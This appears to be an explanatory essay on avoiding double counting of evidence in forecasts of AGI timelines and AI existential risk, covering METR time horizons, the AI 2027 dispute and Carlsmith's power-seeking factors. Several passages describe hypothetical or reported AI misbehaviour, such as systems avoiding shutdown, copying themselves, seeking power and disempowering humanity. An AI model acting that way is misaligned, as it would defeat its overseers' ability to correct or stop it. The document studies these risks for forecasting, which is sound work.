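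It is cleaner to choose the exchange rate without using the ImageNet result, and then update on algorithmic progress once. Someone with no view on whether the rate is 1, 5 or 10 could average the three forecasts and get about 8%. Davidson's 7.0% is about one percentage point lower, so by that standard, letting the ImageNet result influence the choice of rate made AGI look slightly more distant.

### What METR's time horizon measures

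METR gives AI systems a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and estimates how long each task takes a skilled professional. It then fits a curve relating a system's chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A four-hour horizon doesn't mean the system can work alone for four hours, since AI systems usually finish such tasks much faster than people do.

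Any single measurement of a model's time horizon is imprecise. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The slope of the trend is more certain, because horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude and a twofold error at one end hardly changes the slope. Over the long run, horizons doubled every six to seven months.

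Estimates of the recent slope vary more. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about a later METR update, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models from 2024 onwards, or tenfold growth a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a smaller change, with horizons growing 40% faster from October 2024, which would shorten a 7-month doubling time to 5 months. Nobody has timed a person doing most of the longest tasks, so their completion times are estimates, and METR acknowledges that a systematic error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

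### Compute growth in the slope

Whitfill and colleagues offered a theory of what drives the trend. A system's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which is the compute used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, and experiments also need compute. If g is the yearly growth rate of both kinds of compute, the theory gives

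growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × g

where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute, and r is the percentage improvement in algorithms that eventually follows from a 1% rise in experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ at about 0.45 and cited an estimate of about 0.95 for r. On those numbers, a 1% rise in compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.9%. Roughly half of that comes from larger training runs and half from the better algorithms that experiments produce.

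If this is right, a forecaster who extends the 7-month trend and then shortens the doubling time because compute is growing quickly has counted compute growth twice. Shortening it because algorithms are improving would be the same mistake, since the trend already reflects that improvement.

Adjusting a trend for a change in the growth rate of compute isn't double counting, because the slope can't already reflect that change. If compute growth halved, the theory implies that the doubling time would rise from 7 months to 14. Whitfill and colleagues applied the theory to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. In their forecast, the slowdown delays a one-month 50% time horizon from 2029 to 2033, and a one-month 80% time horizon by seven years.

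The evidence for the theory is limited. Its main test used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in training compute but share the same algorithms. Horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though the rise levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The theory also assumes that compute, not labour, limits research. With human researchers included, halving compute growth slowed the horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%, so the assumption makes little difference as long as people do the research, but it could matter a lot once AI systems do much of it.

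Even a forecaster who rejects the theory shouldn't adjust the trend upward for past compute growth. Compute was growing throughout the fitted years, so the slope already includes whatever effect it had. The forecaster needs the theory only to estimate how much a *change* in compute growth would matter.

### AI assistance in the slope

AI systems now help develop their successors, and forecasters often add a speed-up for this. A rise in the time horizon from 8 hours to 167 hours, a working month, would be a 20.9-fold increase and take 4.4 doublings.

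| Assumption | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Horizon doubles every 7 months | 31 months |
| Horizon doubles every 4 months | 18 months |
| Horizon doubles every 4 months, and AI assistance then speeds up progress 1.5-fold | 12 months |

The last row may count AI assistance twice. If the 4-month trend comes from 2024 and 2025, it already reflects some of that assistance, because programmers at AI companies were using AI systems when they built the models in the data.

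The rule is to divide the expected speed-up by its average over the fitted period. Suppose AI assistance made progress 1.2 times as fast, on average, while the models in the trend were being developed, and will make it 1.5 times as fast from now on. The forecaster may then apply a further speed-up of 1.5/1.2, or 1.25, which shortens the forecast from 18 months to about 14. If the average was already 1.5, the forecast stays at 18 months.

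The choice of trend determines how much of the speed-up is left to add. Little useful assistance was available in 2019, so the average speed-up since then was probably close to 1. A forecaster who starts from the 7-month trend can therefore apply nearly all of the 1.5 and reach about 20 months. That is close to the 18 months from the recent trend with nothing added, as expected if assistance caused most of the recent acceleration. The 12-month estimate applies the full speed-up to the faster recent trend.

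The expected speed-up should also refer to overall progress. If AI assistance makes research on algorithms 1.5 times as fast, but half of the horizon's growth comes from larger training runs that the assistance doesn't affect, overall progress is only 1.25 times as fast.

### The dispute over AI 2027

Forecasters argued over this kind of overlap in 2025. That April, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. An accompanying model predicted when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

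The simpler version of the model extended METR's trend for 80% time horizons. It started from 15 minutes in 2025, with a doubling time of about 4.5 months, and made two further assumptions that are easy to confuse:

- **A faster-than-exponential curve.** In roughly 40% to 45% of the simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The first n doublings then take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n)/0.1 months, which never exceeds 45 months however large n is. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value.
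- **AI-assisted research.** In every simulation, AI systems also sped up research more and more on the way to a superhuman coder. One of the modellers, Eli Lifland, expected them to make it about 8.5 times as fast by the end.

One of several reasons given for the faster-than-exponential curve was METR's finding that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, compared with 7 months since 2019.

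A critic objected in an online discussion that this counted evidence twice. The model already assumed that AI assistance was accelerating research, and that assumption alone could explain the shorter doubling time. The shorter doubling time therefore couldn't also justify a curve that bends upwards for other reasons. The critic added that research progress had, if anything, slowed in percentage terms, according to data the authors cited.

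Lifland replied that the two processes are separate and that he saw no reason to leave either out. AI systems may speed up research, and the trend may also be faster than exponential without that help, for example because a two-month project takes mostly the same skills as a one-month project.

Both can be right, because the critic objected to how the evidence was used and Lifland defended the model's structure. The two processes are separate, but one observation can't fully support both. Suppose a forecaster initially gives the upward-bending curve and AI assistance each a 30% chance of being at work, independently of the other. A speed-up like METR's has a 90% chance of appearing if at least one is at work, and a 10% chance if neither is. Observing the speed-up raises the probability of the curve from 30% to 53%. But if the forecaster already assumes that AI assistance is at work, the speed-up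 is equally likely with or without the curve, so the probability of the curve stays at 30%.

The first critic's objection was strong against the AI 2027 model as published, because the AI assistance it assumed would explain most of the speed-up. A second critic, a computational physicist, ran the published equations backwards and found that they implied progress was 66% faster in early 2025 than in 2022. A fall in the doubling time from 7 months to 3.5 makes progress 100% faster, so assistance alone would account for about two-thirds of the increase.

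The objection was much weaker against the model the authors had intended. One author had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30% in 2022–2024, which leaves most of METR's speed-up unexplained. The authors later traced the discrepancy to a bug in how the code estimated past and future assistance. Fixing the bug delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months.

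The speed-up could also enter the model a third way, through the initial doubling time of 4.5 months. For the same rise from 8 hours to 167 hours, using a doubling time of 4 months instead of 7 cuts the wait from 31 months to 18. Also making each doubling 10% shorter than the last cuts it to 15 months, and then adding a 1.5-fold boost from AI assistance cuts it to 10. If the shorter recent doubling time is the only evidence for all three steps, it justifies only the first.

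A more complicated version of the model had a similar problem. It lowered the doubling time at a future date, partly because a faster-than-exponential curve would have shortened it by then, but applied the lower figure to every simulation, including those that assumed an exponential curve. The authors agreed that they had not handled this well but thought it made little difference to the results.

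Lifland tested the importance of AI assistance by removing it, which moved his median from about 2029 to March 2031. The critic did not accept this as a full test because other parameters, such as the reduced doubling time, also reflected expected speed-ups. The objection is fair, since removing one use of a fact does not show the fact's full effect on a forecast if it also influenced other inputs.

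In a longer reply at the end of 2025, the authors agreed that the recent speed-up was not strong evidence for the faster-than-exponential curve and said they relied more on conceptual arguments. The main one is that an AI system better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. This argument does not use METR's speed-up, so combining it with AI assistance is not double counting. However, it shows at most that the trend must eventually become faster than exponential. The second critic had fitted two curves to METR's data almost equally well, and by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon while the other gave a horizon of only a few months.

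### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts a superhuman coder in December 2031 with Lifland's median parameters, while the old model put it in January 2027 if the curve was faster than exponential. The project broke down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less effect from AI assistance before a superhuman coder | 2 years |
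| New estimates for the time horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |

The largest change came from correcting the effect of AI assistance. The old model implicitly assumed that software progress never gets harder, so doubling the speed of research would double the rate of progress forever. Half of the remaining correction to the effect of assistance came from the bug, and half came from more pessimistic assumptions about systems less capable than a superhuman coder.

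The paper kept the faster-than-exponential curve and described it as independent of AI assistance. This is true in the equations, where assistance affects how quickly effective compute grows and the curve determines how much each increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon. But a modeller who looks at the same recent acceleration when choosing the parameters for both can still count it twice.

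Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, dealt with this more carefully. He considered whether the faster growth since 2024 was evidence for the upward-bending curve and leaned toward thinking it was not, for two reasons. Progress on other benchmarks had also sped up, including some where nobody expects faster-than-exponential growth. And AI companies had begun to scale up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts at tasks, but could not keep scaling it at that pace once it took up most of their training compute.

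The timing supports his second reason. Epoch AI found that its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, grew 90% faster from April 2024, roughly when companies began to develop reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that within a few months, companies increased their use of reinforcement learning, and models began writing out their reasoning and using more compute to answer each question. One of the four measures it examined showed no acceleration. That measure allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not targeted.

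A trend fitted to the years after 2024 already reflects the arrival of reasoning models, so a forecaster who uses it and adds a bonus for them would count them twice. The slope may even need to be lowered. According to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, if progress sped up only while reinforcement learning caught up with the rest of training, the speedup would have moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year. Extending the faster slope for a decade would then treat a single gain as if it recurred every year.

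Kokotajlo's version of the model predicted full automation of coding in 2029 with a faster-than-exponential curve and in 2034 with an exponential one. Using the recent 4-month doubling time with the exponential curve moved the date from 2034 to 2030. The recent slope and the upward-bending curve therefore bring the date forward by similar amounts, and someone who believes in the curve only because of the recent slope should use just one of them. The exact shape of the curve matters even more. METR noted that the parameter for how much easier each doubling becomes can move the date anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

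### Faster progress at Anthropic

By late 2026 there was stronger evidence that AI assistance mattered. Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

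METR's main estimate uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reported that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance but thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025.

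The 1.9 multiplier is relative to Anthropic's pace before October 2025. An improvement that would have taken 24 months at that earlier pace would take about 13 months at 1.9 times the pace. A forecaster who fits a trend to the period since October 2025 gets the 13 months directly. If the forecaster then multiplies the pace by 1.7 because AI now helps with research (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7), they count AI assistance twice and the estimate falls to about 7 months.

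A trend that covers both March 2024 to October 2025 (19 months) and October 2025 to December 2026 (14 months) needs a partial adjustment. If the rate of progress was 1 in the first period and 1.9 in the second, the average was about 1.4. A forecaster who fits one line to the whole period and wants to project the current pace can speed it up by 1.9/1.4, which is also about 1.4, but not by the full 1.9. It is easy to get this wrong when relying on news coverage. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports only that development is about twice as fast as a year ago, so a reader can't tell from it which trend to multiply.

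METR's baseline also includes an earlier acceleration, because it begins around when Epoch AI's index sped up by 90%. A forecaster who starts from a 2022–2023 trend therefore has two speed-ups to add, while one who starts from 2026 data has none to add.

AI assistance has probably grown during the past year, so its present level may be higher than the average built into a trend fitted to that year, which leaves some room for an update. If Anthropic's pace had reached 2.2 by October 2026, the forecaster could speed up the fitted trend by a factor of 2.2/1.9, reducing the 13 months to 11. To speed it up further, the forecaster would need evidence that assistance will keep improving.

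It is also unclear how much of the 1.9-fold acceleration will last. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, and another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a one-off jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted the data well. At that pace, the 24-month improvement would take about 15 months. A single line fitted to the same points would count part of the jump as a lasting increase in the growth rate.

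The attribution to AI assistance also matters to the dispute over AI 2027. METR based it on interviews and internal records as well as the trend. A forecaster who accepts that AI assistance accounts for 80% of the acceleration can use only the remaining 20% as evidence that the curve bends upwards by itself, and one-off improvements may explain part of that.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Evidence of another apparent acceleration emerged in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and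 by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

AI-assisted research is one possible cause. A more mundane one is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem in early 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused compute at once. If so, the slow years contributed to the fast months, and a forecaster should not extrapolate from the fast months alone.

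If the first line covers about three and a quarter years and the second about nine months, loss fell by about 0.19 in total, or 0.047 a year. That is twice the earlier rate but less than a third of the recent one. Someone who projects 0.156 a year and then adds a further gain because OpenAI "still has years of postponed improvements to apply" would count those improvements twice, since they are part of what made the recent line so steep.

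The loss data also overlap with capability trends. A model that predicts text better usually does better on benchmarks, so a capabilities index that includes OpenAI's 2026 models already reflects some of the fall in loss. Multiplying the index's growth by seven would count that part twice. It would also wrongly treat a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls as a sevenfold change in how fast abilities grow. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, which drove much of the progress after 2024.

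Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which could explain the discrepancy.

For a forecaster who already has a capability trend through late 2026, the loss data could add information if better pretraining will produce gains that the benchmarks don't yet show, for instance because reinforcement learning has not caught up with the new base models. The likelihood ratio should then compare how probable such a fall in loss is under fast and slow future progress, given the benchmark scores that the same models have already achieved. If the forecaster's trend had predicted part of the fall, that part should also be left out.

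## Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI

An estimate of how dangerous AI will be usually includes a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. Anyone who adopts the estimate and then raises it because AI is coming soon may be counting that forecast twice.

### Carlsmith's six factors

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems will escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, which is roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He multiplied the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones being true.

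| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and beat the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
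| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

or about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises.

Carlsmith based the 65% for the first factor, the timeline, on his own forecast of AI progress, expert opinion and recent research at Open Philanthropy, which presumably included the work of Davidson and Cotra. Someone who starts from his 5% and raises it because of Cotra's compute forecasts or optimistic surveys would therefore be counting that evidence twice.

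If faster progress affects only the first factor, it can raise that factor from 65% to at most 100%. An increase to 100% multiplies the total by 1/0.65, or 1.54, and gives 7.9%. An increase to 90% gives 7.1%. Anyone who doubles the 5% because "AI is coming sooner than we thought" must also be changing another factor, and should say which one and why.

Carlsmith argued that if AI abilities grow very rapidly, people will have less time to learn from early failures and correct them, which could raise the fourth and fifth factors. An early arrival also leaves more years before 2070 for things to go wrong.

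The later factors may already allow for some of the effect of rapid progress. Suppose that the fifth factor's 40% is an average of 60% if progress is rapid and 30% if it is gradual, with a one-in-three chance of rapid progress. Learning that progress will be rapid raises this factor to 60%. With the first factor at 100%, the total rises to 11.9%. Raising the 60% again because rapid progress leaves little time for correction would count the speed of progress twice.

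### Doubts that enter several factors

Multiplying the probabilities of a series of premises can also make AI look too safe. Carlsmith warned that people may struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. The same reason for doubt can then lower the probabilities of several premises when it should lower only one.

For example, suppose there is a 40% chance that governments and companies respond competently to early warnings, which would prevent both the trillion-dollar damage and the loss of human control. Suppose also that without such a response, both are certain. The fourth factor is then 60%. The fifth factor should be 100%, because the damage occurs only without a competent response. A forecaster who also sets the fifth factor at 60%, counting the chance of a competent response twice, gets 36% for the two together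 instead of the correct 60%.

Carlsmith's factors may contain some of this overlap. He expected people to respond to early failures, which was one reason he doubted the fourth premise. For the fifth, he thought the world might still correct the problem after the damage. This isn't necessarily double counting, since a trillion-dollar disaster could provoke a response that smaller failures had not, but the fifth factor should include only the chance of that additional response.

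Readers can also repeat a discount Carlsmith already made. He suspected that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, and noted that most of the people he discussed AI risk with were already worried about it. He says he tried "hazily" to allow for both in his probabilities. Halving his 5% estimate for the same two reasons makes sense only if his allowance was too small.

### The revision to more than 10%

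In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. A change in the first factor, the timeline, could not have done this alone, because even raising it to 100% would have brought the estimate to only 7.9%. If the first factor stayed at 65%, the product of the other five must have risen from 7.9% to more than 15%.

Carlsmith explained the change in a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. The 5% total and the 65% timeline together implied that he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe once such systems existed. He expected to be much more frightened than that when faced with machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion. He acknowledged that he might have received worrying evidence in the meantime, but thought he might simply have been wrong in 2021.

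Carlsmith's upward revision was at least partly a correction to his prior, and correcting a prior isn't double counting. His original estimate of 5% included the arrival of powerful AI but, in his later view, understated the danger that would follow. Someone who adopts the revised figure and raises it again because real systems turn out to be frightening may be double counting, since Carlsmith raised it partly in anticipation of that reaction.

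### Predictable updating

The essay's main argument rests on a rule called conservation of expected evidence: a forecaster's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after seeing the evidence. Carlsmith used GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model, as an example. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart", in which case the probability of catastrophe is 50%. If it isn't, the probability is 10%. The probability today should be

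0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

If the model turns out to be scary smart, the forecaster should move from 42% to 50%. The rise is small because the forecaster had already given this outcome an 80% chance when estimating 42%.

Suppose the odds of catastrophe are 1 to 1 with a scary-smart model and 1 to 9 without one, and a forecaster's prior of 42% already averages over both cases. If the model arrives, the correct likelihood ratio is 1.4, which raises the probability to 50%. A forecaster who double counts would multiply the odds by 9 instead and reach 87%. The ratio of 9 compares a world that has the model with a world that doesn't, so it can't be applied to a prior that already includes both.

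A forecaster can follow the rule and still predict the direction of an update. Here, an 80% chance of a rise of 8 percentage points is balanced by a 20% chance of a fall of 32. But the rule limits how large a likely rise can be. A forecaster can give at most a 50% chance to their probability doubling and at most a 10% chance to its rising tenfold.

Carlsmith compares his risk estimate to an example he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. People in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall would be big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If they pass the point where a sign would have announced "no waterfall", the risk rises to 10%, even though they still expect to survive. Similarly, someone who accepted all six of Carlsmith's original factors should expect to move from 5.1% towards 7.9% as powerful AI approaches. Moving to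 50% would require evidence that powerful AI is more dangerous than they had assumed, just as the people in the boat would need evidence that the waterfall is big.

A forecaster can also reasonably raise an estimate many times in a row. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, a forum post, considers someone who believes that AI will cause a catastrophe unless somebody first works out how to make it safe. Suppose a solution has a 50% chance of arriving, spread evenly over ten years. After five years without one, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5/0.75, or 67%. The forecaster was right to raise the estimate every year, because a solution could have arrived at any time and cut the probability to zero.

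### What seeing a system can add

A fair objection is that people's expectations are rarely precise enough for these rules. Someone who expected "impressive" AI by 2026 may have had no view on whether it would hide its mistakes or obey instructions to stop. Observing the system can answer these questions. The forecaster can then update on the answers, using a likelihood ratio conditional on an impressive system having arrived.

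Carlsmith accepts much of this. He generally trusts his future self, who will have more data, and warns against keeping an old estimate just to be consistent. He also doubts that people have a complete set of expectations about their future beliefs. Grace suggested to him that people may be able to hold only part of their evidence in mind at once, so their estimates rise and fall as they think of different considerations.

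These points make it harder to show that a forecaster has double counted evidence, but they don't make a feeling count as evidence. In 2023 Carlsmith read a paper about 25 AI characters living in a simulated town and felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation, although he had already been nearly sure that someone would build a simulation like that. A forecaster who reacts similarly to a new AI model should look for a detail they had not expected. If there isn't one, either their earlier estimate was too low and they should replace it, or the reaction is misleading, like a nervous passenger's fear when the plane takes off.

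The rule applies equally to reassuring evidence. If seeing a dangerous-looking system would raise someone's estimate of catastrophic risk, not seeing one should lower it. Carlsmith recalls hearing a worried person say they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort, which breaks this rule.

### AI misbehaviour reported in 2026

Reports of AI misbehaviour in 2026 should move some estimates much more than others. Carlsmith, for example, already assumed a good deal of misbehaviour when he estimated the risk at 5%. He expected "a good number of warning shots" before any really damaging failure, and thought it plausible that deployed systems would steal money or manipulate people on a large scale before humans brought them under control.

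The reports bear most directly on his third factor, the 40% chance that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones. Suppose one forecaster thought such reports had a 95% chance of appearing by 2026 if that premise was true and an 80% chance if it was false. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.2, which would raise the factor from 40% to 44% and the total from 5.1% to 5.7%. If another forecaster agreed on the 95% but replaced the 80% with 20%, the ratio would be 4.75, and the factor would rise to 76% and the total to 9.8%.

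Both updates are consistent. It would be inconsistent to say "this is exactly what I predicted" and then make the larger one.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues collected this kind of expectation in advance. In spring 2023 they asked 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics how certain findings by 2030 would change their probability of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization) by 2100. The table gives the median answers.

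| Finding by 2030 | Group | Chance of the finding | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive system after it seeks power | Concerned | 30% | 30% | 18% |
| | Sceptics | 5% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
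| Four peer-reviewed studies show AI pursuing subgoals such as self-preservation | Concerned | 65% | 21% | 21% |
| | Sceptics | 14% | 0.15% | 0.10% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so a row doesn't describe any one person's beliefs.)

The first finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold, because the sceptics hardly expected it. The concerned group thought the third finding more likely than not, and it would not change their median estimate. One member of that group explained that such behaviour was not very difficult to demonstrate.

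A sceptic who reads about a misbehaving agent in 2026 shouldn't automatically apply the tenfold increase. The question required evaluators to find three abilities, including successfully avoiding shutdown outside a test environment. One agent that got around a restriction would be much weaker evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues also noted that participants may have imagined different events when they answered, because people who expect dangerous AI tend to picture an alarming case, while sceptics tend to picture one that only technically counts.

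Even the direction of the update can be unclear. Some concerned participants said the first finding would make them slightly less worried, because it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous behaviour early. Someone who had already assumed good monitoring would be counting it twice if they became less worried for that reason.

Several incident reports may provide little more evidence than one. If ten incidents involve the same model and the same flaw in its training, the first provides most of the evidence. Reports may also increase because AI agents are more widely used or developers are more open. An incident can also support one step of the argument much more than another. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises, separates the claim that some misaligned systems will seek power from the claim that they will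 permanently disempower humanity. Misbehaviour that a developer stops within a day may support the first claim but add almost nothing to the second.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The sceptics came from an earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part between June and October 2022. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Discussion did little to narrow the gap between the groups' forecasts.

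*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When the organisers later asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median rose only to 1%. A forecaster who starts from the 0.38% and becomes certain of early AGI because of developments since 2022 should therefore raise the estimate only to about 1%, unless recent systems also show that AGI is more dangerous than the superforecasters thought.

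The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar point in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). He wrote that the main news since 2022 was that AI might arrive sooner, but most participants had already expected AGI by 2100 and disagreed mainly about whether it would be catastrophic. He added that a shorter timeline could increase the danger by leaving less time for safety research, though he doubted that participants who put the risk at 0.4% were relying on such arguments.

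The limit is even tighter for the sceptics in the later study. They gave a median 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and their final median risk was 0.12%. If those were one person's beliefs, the arrival of such AI could raise the risk to at most 0.13%. If it arrived much earlier than expected, a larger increase could be justified, but only because of how the timing affects what happens afterwards.

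### A second result from similar forecasters

The later study seemed to provide further evidence against high AI risk. After participants had worked for a median of 80 hours, the sceptics' estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%.

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited the sceptics from tournament participants who had put the risk of extinction below 1%. This guaranteed a low starting median, so the sceptics' low estimates were not new evidence. The difference between the tournament's 0.38% and the study's 0.12% also does not show that superforecasters had become more confident of safety.

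Sceptics in the study barely changed their minds after engaging closely with the opposing arguments, and both sides could summarise each other's case well. This is some evidence that the sceptics' views don't rest on ignorance of the arguments. It is weaker evidence about AI itself, because the concerned group also largely kept its position, and people may hold on to firm views whether or not they are right.

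Alexander had already lowered his probability of AI-caused extinction from 33% to between 20% and 25% in response to the tournament. When the second study appeared, he wrote in *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024) that he had updated "last time they got this result" and was "not going to keep updating on every new study". Moving from 33% to 20% halves the odds, and halving them again for the second study would have taken him to 11%.

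He was right to refuse that second halving, but a small update might still have been reasonable. He doubted the tournament partly because many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction and had little time to absorb them. Rosenberg and colleagues quoted this objection and found moderate evidence against it. Suppose that, given the tournament result, sceptics had an 80% chance of keeping their view after 80 hours if catastrophe was coming and 95% if it wasn't. The conditional likelihood ratio is then 0.84, which would lower a probability of 20% to about 17%.

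The drop in the concerned group's estimate to 20% overlaps with other evidence. Six of the 11 members lowered their estimates, and three of those six cited how policymakers or the public responded to AI risk after GPT-4's release. A forecaster who had already become more hopeful because of that response would be counting it twice if they treated those three members' lower estimates as another reason for hope.

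Forecasters can also double count evidence by updating on each other's forecasts. In the 2023 study, the most informative thing each group could learn by 2030 was whether people like them had changed their minds. Updating on that is sensible if those people have learned something new. But suppose one superforecaster finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, and four others double their odds only because the first did. An outsider who treats the five changes as independent will multiply the odds by 32 and move from 1% to 24%, when the evidence supports only 2%. A commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* described a similar case, in which someone hears one person after another announce the same new belief. A listener who updated on each announcement may have gone too far, and if so should move back.

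## Keeping the prior and the update separate

A forecaster can avoid most double counting by keeping an evidence record, a dated list of the facts behind a forecast, with each fact assigned to one place in the calculation.

An illustrative example set in early 2021 shows how much this can matter. A forecaster adopts Davidson's 7.9% for AGI by 2036, the figure that counts growth in researcher-years. The forecaster then notices that AI research is growing fast, that expert surveys give higher probabilities than Davidson does, and that AI systems have recently improved a lot. Suppose the forecaster gives these facts likelihood ratios of 2, 3 and 3. A probability of 7.9% is odds of 0.086, so the new odds are

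0.086 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 1.54

or a probability of 61%. The ratios are invented, but each looks reasonable by itself. With an evidence record, the same three facts raise the forecast only to about 20%.

### The four steps

1. **Fix the hypothesis and a cut-off date.** Here the hypothesis is AGI by the end of 2036, and the prior uses facts up to the end of 2020. Any projections beyond that date also belong in the record. The 7.9% assumes that total AI researcher-years will keep growing by 11% a year until 2036, so another year of 11% growth would be no reason to update.
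2. **List what the prior already reflects.** This includes facts implied by the choice of reference class. To find them, ask whether the case would still belong in the class if the fact were false. If nobody serious were trying to build AGI, it would not belong among technologies that a serious field is trying to build. The existence of serious efforts is therefore already in the prior.
3. **Give each fact one place.** It can go in the prior, the trial count or a likelihood ratio. If part of a fact is already in the prior, record which part is left.
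4. **Estimate each ratio given everything already used.** The first ratio is conditional on the prior's background information, the second on that information plus the first new fact, and so on.

The record for the example might look like this.

| Fact | Where it counts | What is left for an update |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious research usually takes decades | First-trial probability | Nothing |
| Experts think AGI is feasible | First-trial probability | The dates they expect |
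| AI research grows by 11% a year | Trial count | Departures from 11% |
| Nobody built AGI in 1956–2020 | Trial count | Failures after 2020 |
| Surveys give fairly early dates | Likelihood ratio | Later surveys, if they add something |
| AI systems improved quickly up to 2020 | Likelihood ratio | Progress after 2020 |

Forecasters should record how they reached the prior as well as the number. Davidson's overall estimate of 8% is almost the same as the 7.9%, but it also reflects growth in compute, estimates from biology and some chance that AGI is impossible. A forecaster who starts from the 8% therefore has less evidence left to update on.

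### What the isolated forecaster may know

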